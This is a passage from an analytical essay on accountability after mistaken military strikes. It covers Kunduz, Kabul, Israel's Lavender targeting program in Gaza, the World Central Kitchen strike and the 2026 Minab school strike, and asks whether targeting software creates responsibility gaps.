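The Taliban captured Kunduz in late September 2015. MSF sent the coordinates of its hospital there to American and NATO commands, and the US military put the site on its no-strike list. On the night of 2 October, Afghan troops planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters that they believed insurgents were using. They asked for air support from an American special forces team, which had been fighting for nearly five days.

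*Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), by General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, describes what went wrong. The AC-130 gunship had taken off 69 minutes early for a different emergency, so its crew had neither a normal briefing nor the no-strike list. Its electronics failed during the flight, so it could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages. The crew then believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved about eight miles away, where some of the aircraft's targeting systems were less accurate. An air controller with the special forces sent the correct coordinates for the intelligence headquarters, but the aircraft's system placed them in an open field more than 300 metres away.

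The crew could see that a field was not the target, so they looked for the nearest large building, which was the hospital. Sisk (2016), in *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'*, reports that they repeatedly asked the ground team to confirm the target. The ground team replied after 15 seconds that the large complex was the right one. The crew watched for another ten minutes, saw nine people walking about without weapons, and asked again. The ground team answered that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the people were hostile. Finally the crew asked whether they should hit the T-shaped building, and the ground team replied, "You are clear to engage."

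The controller could not see the building. The Afghan troops' description of the headquarters roughly matched the hospital, so each answer seemed to confirm the crew's choice, even though the controller and the crew were talking about different places.

The sensor error explains only how the mistake began. When the gunship returned to its usual orbit, its system correctly pointed to the headquarters, but Campbell said that the crew stayed fixed on the physical description and did not rely on the coordinates. The crew were right to distrust the system when it showed them a field, but they should not have disregarded it later. Neither decision fits automation bias. As on the Vincennes, the system had the correct information before anyone fired, but the crew relied on what their colleagues said.

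The crew's headquarters at Bagram Airfield had one more chance to stop the attack. A minute before firing, the crew sent it the hospital's coordinates. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. They had no video from the aircraft, and they believed that the soldiers on the ground needed immediate protection. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF telephoned Bagram within about 12 minutes, but commanders took roughly another 17 to realise what was happening, by which time the attack was ending or already over.

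### Sixteen people disciplined and nobody prosecuted

According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Because nobody involved had known that the building was a hospital, the investigators did not call this a war crime, a label the command said was typically reserved for intentional acts. But PBS (2016) reported that the investigators called the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist".

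The investigators identified 16 people whose conduct might warrant discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reported that the military suspended one officer from command and sent them out of Afghanistan, reprimanded seven people, sent six to counselling and ordered two to retrain. The group included a two-star general, the gunship's crew and members of the special forces. The military withheld their names and did not publicly say which measure the general received.

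All of these were administrative sanctions. American military law punishes negligence as well as war crimes, so the finding that nobody had committed a war crime does not explain why nobody was court-martialed. The Navy later charged the McCain's captain with negligent homicide over deaths he had not intended. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, commanders stopped at administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and there were mitigating factors such as the equipment failures. The summary adds that the armed services could still deny people promotion or discharge them.

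BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing* reported that MSF called the punishments "out of proportion" to the deaths and the destruction of a protected hospital. Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group, argued that the failures looked like gross negligence and deserved a criminal investigation. *U.S. Department of Defense Releases Report of Investigation* (2017) noted that international lawyers disagreed about whether an attack that is reckless rather than intentional can be a war crime.

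The commanders' leniency is easier to defend for the crew than for the special forces commander on the ground. The crew had bad equipment, lacked the no-strike list, and had asked three times whether they had the right building. The ground commander could not see either building and relied mainly on information from his Afghan partners. The investigators found that, in the circumstances, he did not have the authority to direct the crew to attack. Even if he did not know that the building was a hospital, he would have known that he could not see it. A prosecutor would have had at least an arguable case of dereliction against him, though five days of heavy fighting would have counted in his favour.

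### Was Kunduz a moral crumple zone?

Devitt gives the Kunduz punishments as a military example of a moral crumple zone, with "no responsibility taken at higher levels" for the combination of people and technology that led to the attack. She draws on a 2021 book by the journalist Jessica Donati, but a passage from Donati in Devitt's own footnote lists a general among those punished. Sanctions for 16 people at several levels, including a two-star general far removed from the firing, are close to the opposite of blame concentration. The people nearest the weapon also had real control, since the crew could have held their fire and the ground commander could have admitted that he could not identify the target.

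Devitt's reading is stronger as a claim about what people were punished for. Campbell divided the investigators' recommendations into those about "systems and processes", which his command would change, and those about "individual accountability", which would go through military justice and administrative procedures. He counted the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the no-strike list as a failure of systems and processes, along with the way his forces planned and approved operations in Kunduz. But people had designed those procedures, or had failed to. After the attack, the military began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, which would have given this crew the hospital's location despite the early launch and the broken electronics. If that was feasible in November, someone could probably have ordered it in September.

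The military may have disciplined the general for this kind of failure, but it has not said so. Campbell led the command whose procedures had failed, and he decided what should happen to 12 of the 16. He had brought in investigators from outside Afghanistan, which made the fact-finding more independent than Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes, but the chain of command still decided on discipline. Donati writes that MSF asked who in that chain was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.

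### The drone strike in Kabul

In August 2021, during the evacuation that ended the war, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans outside Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days after the bombing, they used drones to follow such a car for about eight hours.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching the video linked one of his stops to the Islamic State group and mistook the water containers that he and his colleagues loaded into the car for explosives. The missile struck as Ahmadi arrived home, where his family's children had come out to meet him. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted its mistake 19 days after the attack. By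 then, the New York Times had reconstructed Ahmadi's movements and shown that they were innocent.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that it had been an honest mistake and that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. Crootof identifies the same bias in the Kunduz attack. Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but thought that someone who was not looking for the child could easily miss it.

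Said left discipline to the commanders. Two senior generals recommended no punishment for anyone, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, attributed the strike to a breakdown in procedures, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

That explanation is hard to accept in full. Said recommended that in future a separate team challenge the assumptions of those preparing a strike, which implies that nobody had effectively done so in Kabul. An analyst told to expect a bomb in a white Corolla had a fair excuse for misreading the containers. The officers who organised the work had less of an excuse, because confirmation bias was a well-known danger and had contributed to the Kunduz disaster six years earlier. Their fault may have been small, since they were working under great pressure during a dangerous evacuation, but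 the lack of a legal violation does not prove that they were blameless.

Equipment also contributed less to the Kabul mistake than to the one at Kunduz. The drones' cameras showed what was there, and the people watching had hours to study it. If the military punished people according to how good a chance they had to avoid the error, someone involved in the Kabul strike would probably have received at least counselling, as six people did after Kunduz.

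### How often inquiries lead to discipline

Kunduz looks like the exception compared with a much larger group of strikes. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (December 2021), the New York Times journalist Azmat Khan examined confidential military files on the air war against the Islamic State. The newspaper had obtained 1,311 assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. None included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

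Most of those reports could not have led to discipline, because the military accepted only 216 of them as credible. No discipline was found in those 216 cases, but if they were a random sample with complete records, the true rate of discipline could still be as high as about 1.4%. At that rate, a sample of this size would show no discipline about one time in 20.

The files meet neither condition. The Times obtained fewer than half of the military's assessments. These were mainly meant to decide whether a report of civilian deaths was credible, so they might not record a later reprimand. The files also do not cover Afghanistan, so they leave out both Kunduz and Kabul. Some of the deaths came from strikes in which commanders had expected civilian casualties and judged them proportionate to the military gain. Those deaths raise their own moral questions, but the law permits such strikes, so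 discipline would not normally follow.

The absence of findings also reflects how little the military investigated. Across the 1,311 assessments, its investigators visited the site of a strike once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. At Kunduz, they visited the hospital and interviewed more than 65 people. The hospital belonged to a famous organisation whose staff could call Washington during the attack, which most families in Mosul or Raqqa could not do.

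Even a closer inquiry may produce no public finding of fault. The monitoring group Airwars describes an American investigation of a 2017 strike at al-Jinah in Syria. The officer who presented the results told reporters that the strike had killed one civilian and was legal, despite several failures to identify religious buildings in the area beforehand. When Airwars wrote about the case, the military had not published any version of the investigation.

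Neither the Times review nor the research Crootof cites gives the rate of discipline after misidentifications alone, which would be the most useful figure for comparison with targeting software. That research covered more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. In Devitt's summary of a similar 2023 analysis, one recurring error is to have correct information about a threat but mistake its location, as the Kunduz crew did. Crootof adds that the Pentagon later hired about 166 people to help prevent such mistakes and has since eliminated the posts. So misidentification was common long before anyone could blame it on AI, and the known record of discipline consists mostly of individual cases that attracted public attention.

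### What AI would have to add

Few mistaken strikes lead to discipline, so a strike that involved AI would probably have gone unpunished without it too, and the lack of punishment is weak evidence that AI caused a responsibility gap. At Kunduz and Kabul, people could have prevented the deaths by returning to the coordinates, checking a list or questioning what a video showed. A gap caused by AI would have to pass Himmelreich's test, which requires that nobody is to blame for an error that would have been a human analyst's fault if an analyst had made it.

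AI could also leave more deaths unpunished without creating a gap in that strict sense. The commanders treated equipment failure as a mitigating factor at Kunduz, even though the targeting system was working correctly again before the crew fired. People would have the same excuse more often if they used software that nobody can fully explain. Detecting this effect would require comparing strikes in which people had similar time and information, to see whether the sanctions were lighter when a program had proposed the target.

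A program could also change the evidence available to investigators. After the Kunduz strike, they were able to quote the crew's questions and the ground team's answers word for word, which showed who had doubts and who dismissed them. If a program had ranked the hospital as a likely headquarters, they might have learned that the crew accepted the ranking but not what had produced it. That would have made it harder to hold anyone to account, including people who were at fault. Good records of the program's data and outputs could instead make it easier to assign responsibility, since much of the reasoning behind the Kabul strike took place in the heads of people watching a screen.

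Blame concentration would require harsher treatment than the baseline for the person who approved the strike. The gunship's crew circled the hospital for more than an hour, had doubts, fired anyway and faced no court-martial. If the same military prosecuted an officer for approving a program's mistaken target after a minute's review, the use of software would be one plausible explanation for the difference.

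## Gaza: approving targets proposed by software

Israeli intelligence officers have described approving targets that a program called Lavender proposed in large numbers, whereas no targeting software was involved at Kunduz or Kabul. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on interviews with six officers who served in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of what the officers said.

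### How Lavender ranked people

The officers said that in earlier wars Israel bombed militants in their family homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after an officer had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing. It did not know who most of the junior members were, so it used Lavender to identify them.

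The program learned from data about known members of Hamas and a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave examples of such characteristics for a similar machine, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

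People set the threshold, the rating at which someone became a target. The list held about 37,000 names at its peak, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., but the number rose and fell with the threshold. B. said superiors shouted at his team for more targets, and that the team lowered the threshold on days when it had too few.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. But an error rate measured at one threshold doesn't reliably predict the rate at a lower one, which adds people who look less like known militants. B. said a broader definition brought in police officers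 and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have taught the program to treat their habits as suspicious.

### The 20-second approval

For a junior suspect, the officer only had to confirm that the target was male, for instance by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, but two of the officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when the man came home, and aircraft then bombed the house.

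The voice check caught an error only if Lavender had picked a woman. According to B., most of its mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the check would miss all of these.

This is the clearest reported instance of a nominal approver, because the officers lacked time, information and authority. They had seconds for each target, they did not have to look at the raw intelligence, and their superiors told them in effect to treat Lavender's choice as an order. The Patriot crews also had very little time, but they thought a missile was about to hit them. A man at home with his family posed no such threat, so the army could have allowed more time. Sixty 20-second checks take 20 minutes, which suggests that the procedure kept them short more than the length of the shift did. One officer defended the practice, saying that a junior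 militant was not worth the manpower and that an army at war has to live with the margin of error.

The approvers have a weaker excuse than the officer in the invented clinic case, because they knew the error rate. An officer who approved 50 men in a day could expect about five to be mistakes, without knowing which. Simpson would absolve them because they used an authorised system as directed, but they knew from its record that it would misidentify some people. They deserve some blame for imposing a risk they knew about, but much less than whoever saw the 10% error rate and then removed the checks, because those people controlled the procedure. If the officers' account is right, Lavender left no responsibility gap.

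Some officers could also do more than approve targets. One told Abraham that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later thought this had been a serious decision, and said nobody at a high level made such decisions.

### What the military denies and what remains unconfirmed

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military had cleared for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each target.

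The IDF and the officers could both be telling the truth about the directives, since an army can require a check that its officers do not carry out. The denial about prediction is harder to believe, because in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold, although people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

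Israel therefore very probably had a program of this kind. The evidence that officers approved its choices in 20 seconds comes from anonymous witnesses, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the IDF opens its systems. One witness said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but others said the army did not authorise automatic use of the lists until about two weeks in. Nobody outside the military knows how many people on the list it bombed, or how many of the dead were listed by mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

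### No known sanction over a target proposed by software

Published records of Israeli investigations up to the autumn of 2026 contain no case in which the military investigated or punished anyone over a target that software had proposed, whether an officer who approved the target, a commander who set the procedure or a developer who built the program. Other armies, including the American forces that used targeting software in 2026, therefore have no Israeli precedent to follow.

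Some cases may not be public. The military's General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism (FFAM) examines possible violations and passes its findings to military lawyers, who decide whether to open a criminal investigation. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* says these findings are legally privileged and infers that the lawyers have made some decisions without announcing them.

The system is also badly suited to finding this kind of fault. According to the IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024), a civilian's death does not usually suggest a crime by itself, because lawful operations also kill civilians. The FFAM looks for "exceptional" incidents. If the army has accepted a 10% error rate in advance, a mistaken strike by an officer who followed the procedure is an expected result, and only an inquiry into the procedure itself would find anything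 wrong.

Such an inquiry is unlikely. *How Israel plans to whitewash its war crimes in Gaza*, a +972 Magazine article by a researcher who wrote a 2024 report for the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din, argues that the system has never examined policies on the use of force or the people who made them. The Military Advocate General, who heads the military's lawyers, is responsible for both legal advice on targeting and prosecutions. According to Just Security, separate departments do the two jobs, which protects individual cases from interference. But both answer to the same general, who would have to decide whether advice from subordinates had contributed to a crime.

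### How often Israeli inquiries end in punishment

Yesh Din has monitored the FFAM for about a decade, and a member of its staff reports the results in +972 Magazine's *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*. Before October 2023, the military referred 664 incidents in Gaza to the FFAM. Of these, 41 led to criminal investigations and one, or about 0.15%, led to a conviction. The convicted man, a tank commander who had authorised the shooting of a farmer, received 30 days of military work.

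The present war has produced a similar record so far. The military referred at least 1,456 incidents to the FFAM by the end of July 2024, and two years later it had finished assessing only about 150. Military police also opened at least 72 investigations without waiting for the FFAM. Courts have convicted two soldiers of harming Palestinians, one for abusing detainees and one for looting. Neither case concerned an attack on a mistaken target. Only six of the 74 investigations that the military had announced by August 2024 were about the illegal use of force, so few could have concerned such an attack.

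Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British monitoring group, instead searched English-language media for cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli military said it had investigated or would investigate alleged wrongdoing in Gaza or the West Bank. The Guardian's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse* reports that AOAV found 52. One ended in a prison sentence and five in some other finding of a violation. The other 46 cases make up the headline's 88%. That figure is misleading, because 39 of them were unresolved and the military had closed only seven without finding fault. The military found a violation in nearly half of the 13 cases with a known outcome, but this is not an estimate of the general rate, because every case in the sample had already attracted international attention.

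### The World Central Kitchen strike

One of AOAV's five cases is the best-known example of Israeli officers losing their posts over a mistaken strike. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones destroyed three vehicles carrying staff of World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven people. DW's *Israel fires officers over deadly drone attack on aid convoy* (2024) reported that the dead included an Australian and three Britons. Nobody has tied the strike to Lavender, and in the military's account, people misread what they saw.

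Israel Hayom's *IDF dismisses 2 officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024) reported that a colonel had authorised the strikes because one major, watching grainy drone footage, thought that someone in the convoy was armed. The army's rules required several reasons for treating a person as a threat. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) gives a fuller account that is more favourable to the officers. It reports that troops had earlier seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks, and that the charity had hired armed guards without telling the military. While the convoy was on its way to the warehouse, the troops judged that Hamas had taken it over. After it unloaded, they mistook several people for gunmen. When the vehicles those people entered left the agreed route, the troops became more convinced that Hamas operatives were inside. They tracked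 the vehicles for about half an hour and tried unsuccessfully to contact the charity.

Within four days the military removed the colonel and the major from their posts and reprimanded three more senior officers, up to the major general in charge of the Southern Command. In August 2026 it decided against a criminal investigation, finding "serious failures" but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. As at Kunduz, the sanctions were administrative and reached well above the people who chose the target, so this was not blame concentration. The two officers who lost their posts also had real control, because they had half an hour and the colonel could have refused permission until someone reached the charity.

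### Foreign victims, publicity and control

The military may have punished officers in the World Central Kitchen case because they had considerable control, because most of the victims were foreign, or because the case drew worldwide attention. All three were true, so the case cannot show which of them mattered. Other Israeli cases make it a little easier to tell these explanations apart.

The military seems willing to investigate or discipline its own troops even when the victims are not foreigners. On the day it closed the World Central Kitchen case, it opened criminal investigations into two attacks on Palestinians. One had killed five-year-old Hind Rajab, six of her relatives and two paramedics in January 2024. In the other, at Tel al-Sultan in March 2025, troops killed 15 people, including medics. The deputy commander of a reconnaissance unit had already lost his post over the Tel al-Sultan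 attack.

Publicity is a better predictor of whether military prosecutors act. Frankel and Magdy (2026) report in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* that the military first said the vehicles at Tel al-Sultan had approached without headlights or emergency signals, then retracted this after phone footage showed their lights flashing. According to FIPA (2022), Yesh Din had observed years earlier that military prosecutors act mainly on obvious incidents that someone has filmed. In Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*, Yesh Din's data coordinator says the few indictments usually follow from chance or "a specific pressure". The convicted looter, for example, had tried to deposit stolen cash that the bank found was counterfeit.

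But publicity often doesn't lead to a result. An airstrike that killed 45 people in a tent camp in Rafah in May 2024 made news around the world, and the inquiry was still unresolved more than a year later. Pressure can also protect soldiers. In March 2026, after a backlash in Israel, the Military Advocate General withdrew charges against five reservists accused of abusing a detainee.

A person's control over a harm predicts very little, on its own, about whether they will be charged. Yesh Din's *Law Enforcement on Israeli Soldiers Suspected of Harming Palestinians* (2024) uses the military's replies to freedom-of-information requests about the West Bank, where soldiers are often close to the people they harm. Of 862 complaints from 2018 to 2022, 13 (1.5%) led to indictments. For killings the rate was 0.4%. Some of those killings happened in combat and may have been lawful. But a soldier who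 beats a driver at a checkpoint has far more control over the harm than an officer approving a name on a list, and even that soldier will probably not be charged.

Soldiers' beliefs may matter more once an incident has attracted attention. The military declined to open a criminal investigation of troops who fired one shell at a building belonging to Médecins Sans Frontières, because they had fired for a military purpose at what they took to be a military target. It treated their lack of current information about the building as a failing and told commanders to consider lesser measures. If so, publicity largely determines which cases the military examines seriously, and soldiers' beliefs influence what it decides. Five decisions that the military chose to announce are too few to confirm this.

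The officers who approved Lavender's targets would escape blame under either explanation. They had little control over each strike, and a family bombed at home cannot learn that a program proposed the target or which officer spent 20 seconds reviewing it.

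## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using a program called the Maven Smart System to plan strikes, and people soon asked whether AI had chosen the school. The evidence so far suggests that people made the original mistake years earlier, and that some of their successors expected the software to catch it.

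### The strike and the number of dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, and rescuers pulled a few surviving children from the rubble of its prayer room. The fullest account of the strike comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation.

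The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. According to a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials had the wrong intelligence and thought the building was an arms depot. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the naval base had hit the school by accident.

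Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 180. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175, and OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) cited a reported 168. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the figure at about 180. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives lower counts of 156 from Minab's prosecutor and 157 from independent investigators. Counts of the children killed are closer together, at 120 and 123.

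### How the school stayed on the target list

American targeting staff work from a database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency oversees it. American databases had listed the Minab compound as a military site for years. By 2017, according to Erfan's summary, new walls and separate entrances had apparently separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

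An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

Old imagery may not fully explain the strike. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the playground had become visible in satellite images. If so, the military's own images already showed a school, and the reviewers either did not look closely or trusted the label over the images.

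The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described long-standing deficiencies in the database in 2020, and the automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

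That command was US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign. Middle East Eye, citing the New York Times, reports that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike from the agency's outdated data. They had at least two more chances to find the mistake. One was target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone at CENTCOM requested it.

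The other was a final human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who notice an anomaly normally send the target for computer analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is also unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Military experts told him that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new photographs with old ones. This lack of reason for doubt excuses the reviewers only if nobody expected them to make the comparison. An internet search could also have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

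### Fewer people and less time

The Pentagon had staff whose job was to look for this kind of error. According to Erfan's summary, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts that closed most of its civilian-protection units and reduced their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. That is consistent with the roughly 166 hires Crootof mentions. CENTCOM's own team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

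A full team of ten might still have missed the school, because American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or over 100 per person. But many of those targets had been on file long before the war, and a permanent team could have reviewed them in advance, starting with sites near homes, schools and hospitals. Cutting the team to one person made such a review nearly impossible.

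Attacking a thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on Minab. Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably a "deliberate target", one that planners had selected in advance from a list CENTCOM had built up over decades. The rush therefore cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong from 2019 until the winter of 2026, but it did shorten the final checks. According to Erfan's summary, the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff with far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts.

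### What the staff expected of Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone footage automatically. The current system, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other data on one screen, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. It also uses large language models such as Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. Work on target lists that once took hours now takes minutes.

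Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, such as the file on Minab, but it did not. This resembles the errors of omission that Kahn and colleagues describe, except that in the usual case the machine is supposed to give an alert and fails. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that is correct, the staff were expecting a warning that the software had no function to provide.

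The staff's responsibility depends heavily on where that expectation came from. If commanders or Palantir's trainers told the staff that Maven checked its data, the staff had a fair excuse for relying on it when it gave no warning. If they only assumed it, they had a duty to find out, and so did the officers who let them work so quickly. The public evidence does not show which happened or how many people shared the belief.

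There is also no public evidence that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, which would not include a fixed compound already on file. Even if Claude suggested the school based on the target database, it would have been repeating an error that people had left there.

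### From Iran to Claude to human error

According to ProPublica, President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March, without providing evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran", while Hegseth, standing next to him, said it was under investigation. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The United States was the only country in the war firing Tomahawks, and some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible. Trump later said he was not certain who was to blame, and then that he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

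By 11 March, journalists were reporting that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Many critics already suspected that AI was involved. The strike came days after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company's military model a supply chain risk. American forces had also reportedly used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that few outsiders knew how Maven worked. They therefore had little basis for judging the suspicion. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists Maven and Claude as "alleged implicated" systems in the strike.

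Officials soon told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A week later, Albergotti reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to prepare target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

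The sources were probably right about where the error began. Their claim that AI would have avoided it is weaker, since the military was using Maven at the time and Maven did not catch it. Software can search more sources only if someone connects it to them and asks it to search. Blaming human error also suited the Pentagon because it protected Maven's reputation, much as Elish would expect. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes plans to give Maven permanent funding across the armed forces. But Albergotti's sources blamed thousands of analysts as a group, which does not make any particular person answer for what they did.

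In April, Crootof argued that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if investigators confirmed that AI had contributed. In her view, the cause was a deeply flawed targeting process, run by a department that had dismantled its own safeguards. AI could spread the effects of bad data faster, but the Pentagon had decided how to use it and which checks to keep.

The later reports mostly support Crootof. They describe an unconnected tool, a neglected database and a civilian-protection team with one member, all of which were the government's responsibility. But her argument does not show that the companies are blameless. She notes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. This gives contractors less reason to find out what their customers misunderstand about their products.

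### Palantir's denial and its new features

By September the investigators had reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter described this in its headline as the Pentagon blaming AI for the strike, which is misleading because overreliance is something people do.

Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, but after the strike it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule out the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new focus on civilian protection.

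The new functions suggest that an automatic check was feasible, but they do not prove that Palantir was negligent. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of fault, because doing so would discourage repairs. If the Pentagon had ordered software for planning strikes and kept responsibility for checking the data, Palantir could reasonably say that it delivered what its customer wanted. But Palantir sold a product that cut hours of work to minutes, leaving less time in which a person might notice a playground. A careful designer would have asked which checks would be lost as a result. Judging the company's share of the fault requires knowing whether it asked and what the Pentagon answered.

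### The inquiry, Congress and the courts

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. A US official told NPR that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, The Public's Radio reported. The investigators came from outside CENTCOM and submitted their findings to the command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the delay after that was because the military had to look further into failures that went back years and involved many layers. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end".

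The investigation had produced no known public report by early December, and nobody is known to have received even a reprimand. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer in July, noted that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. By contrast, General Campbell publicly explained what had gone wrong in the Kunduz strike within two months of it.

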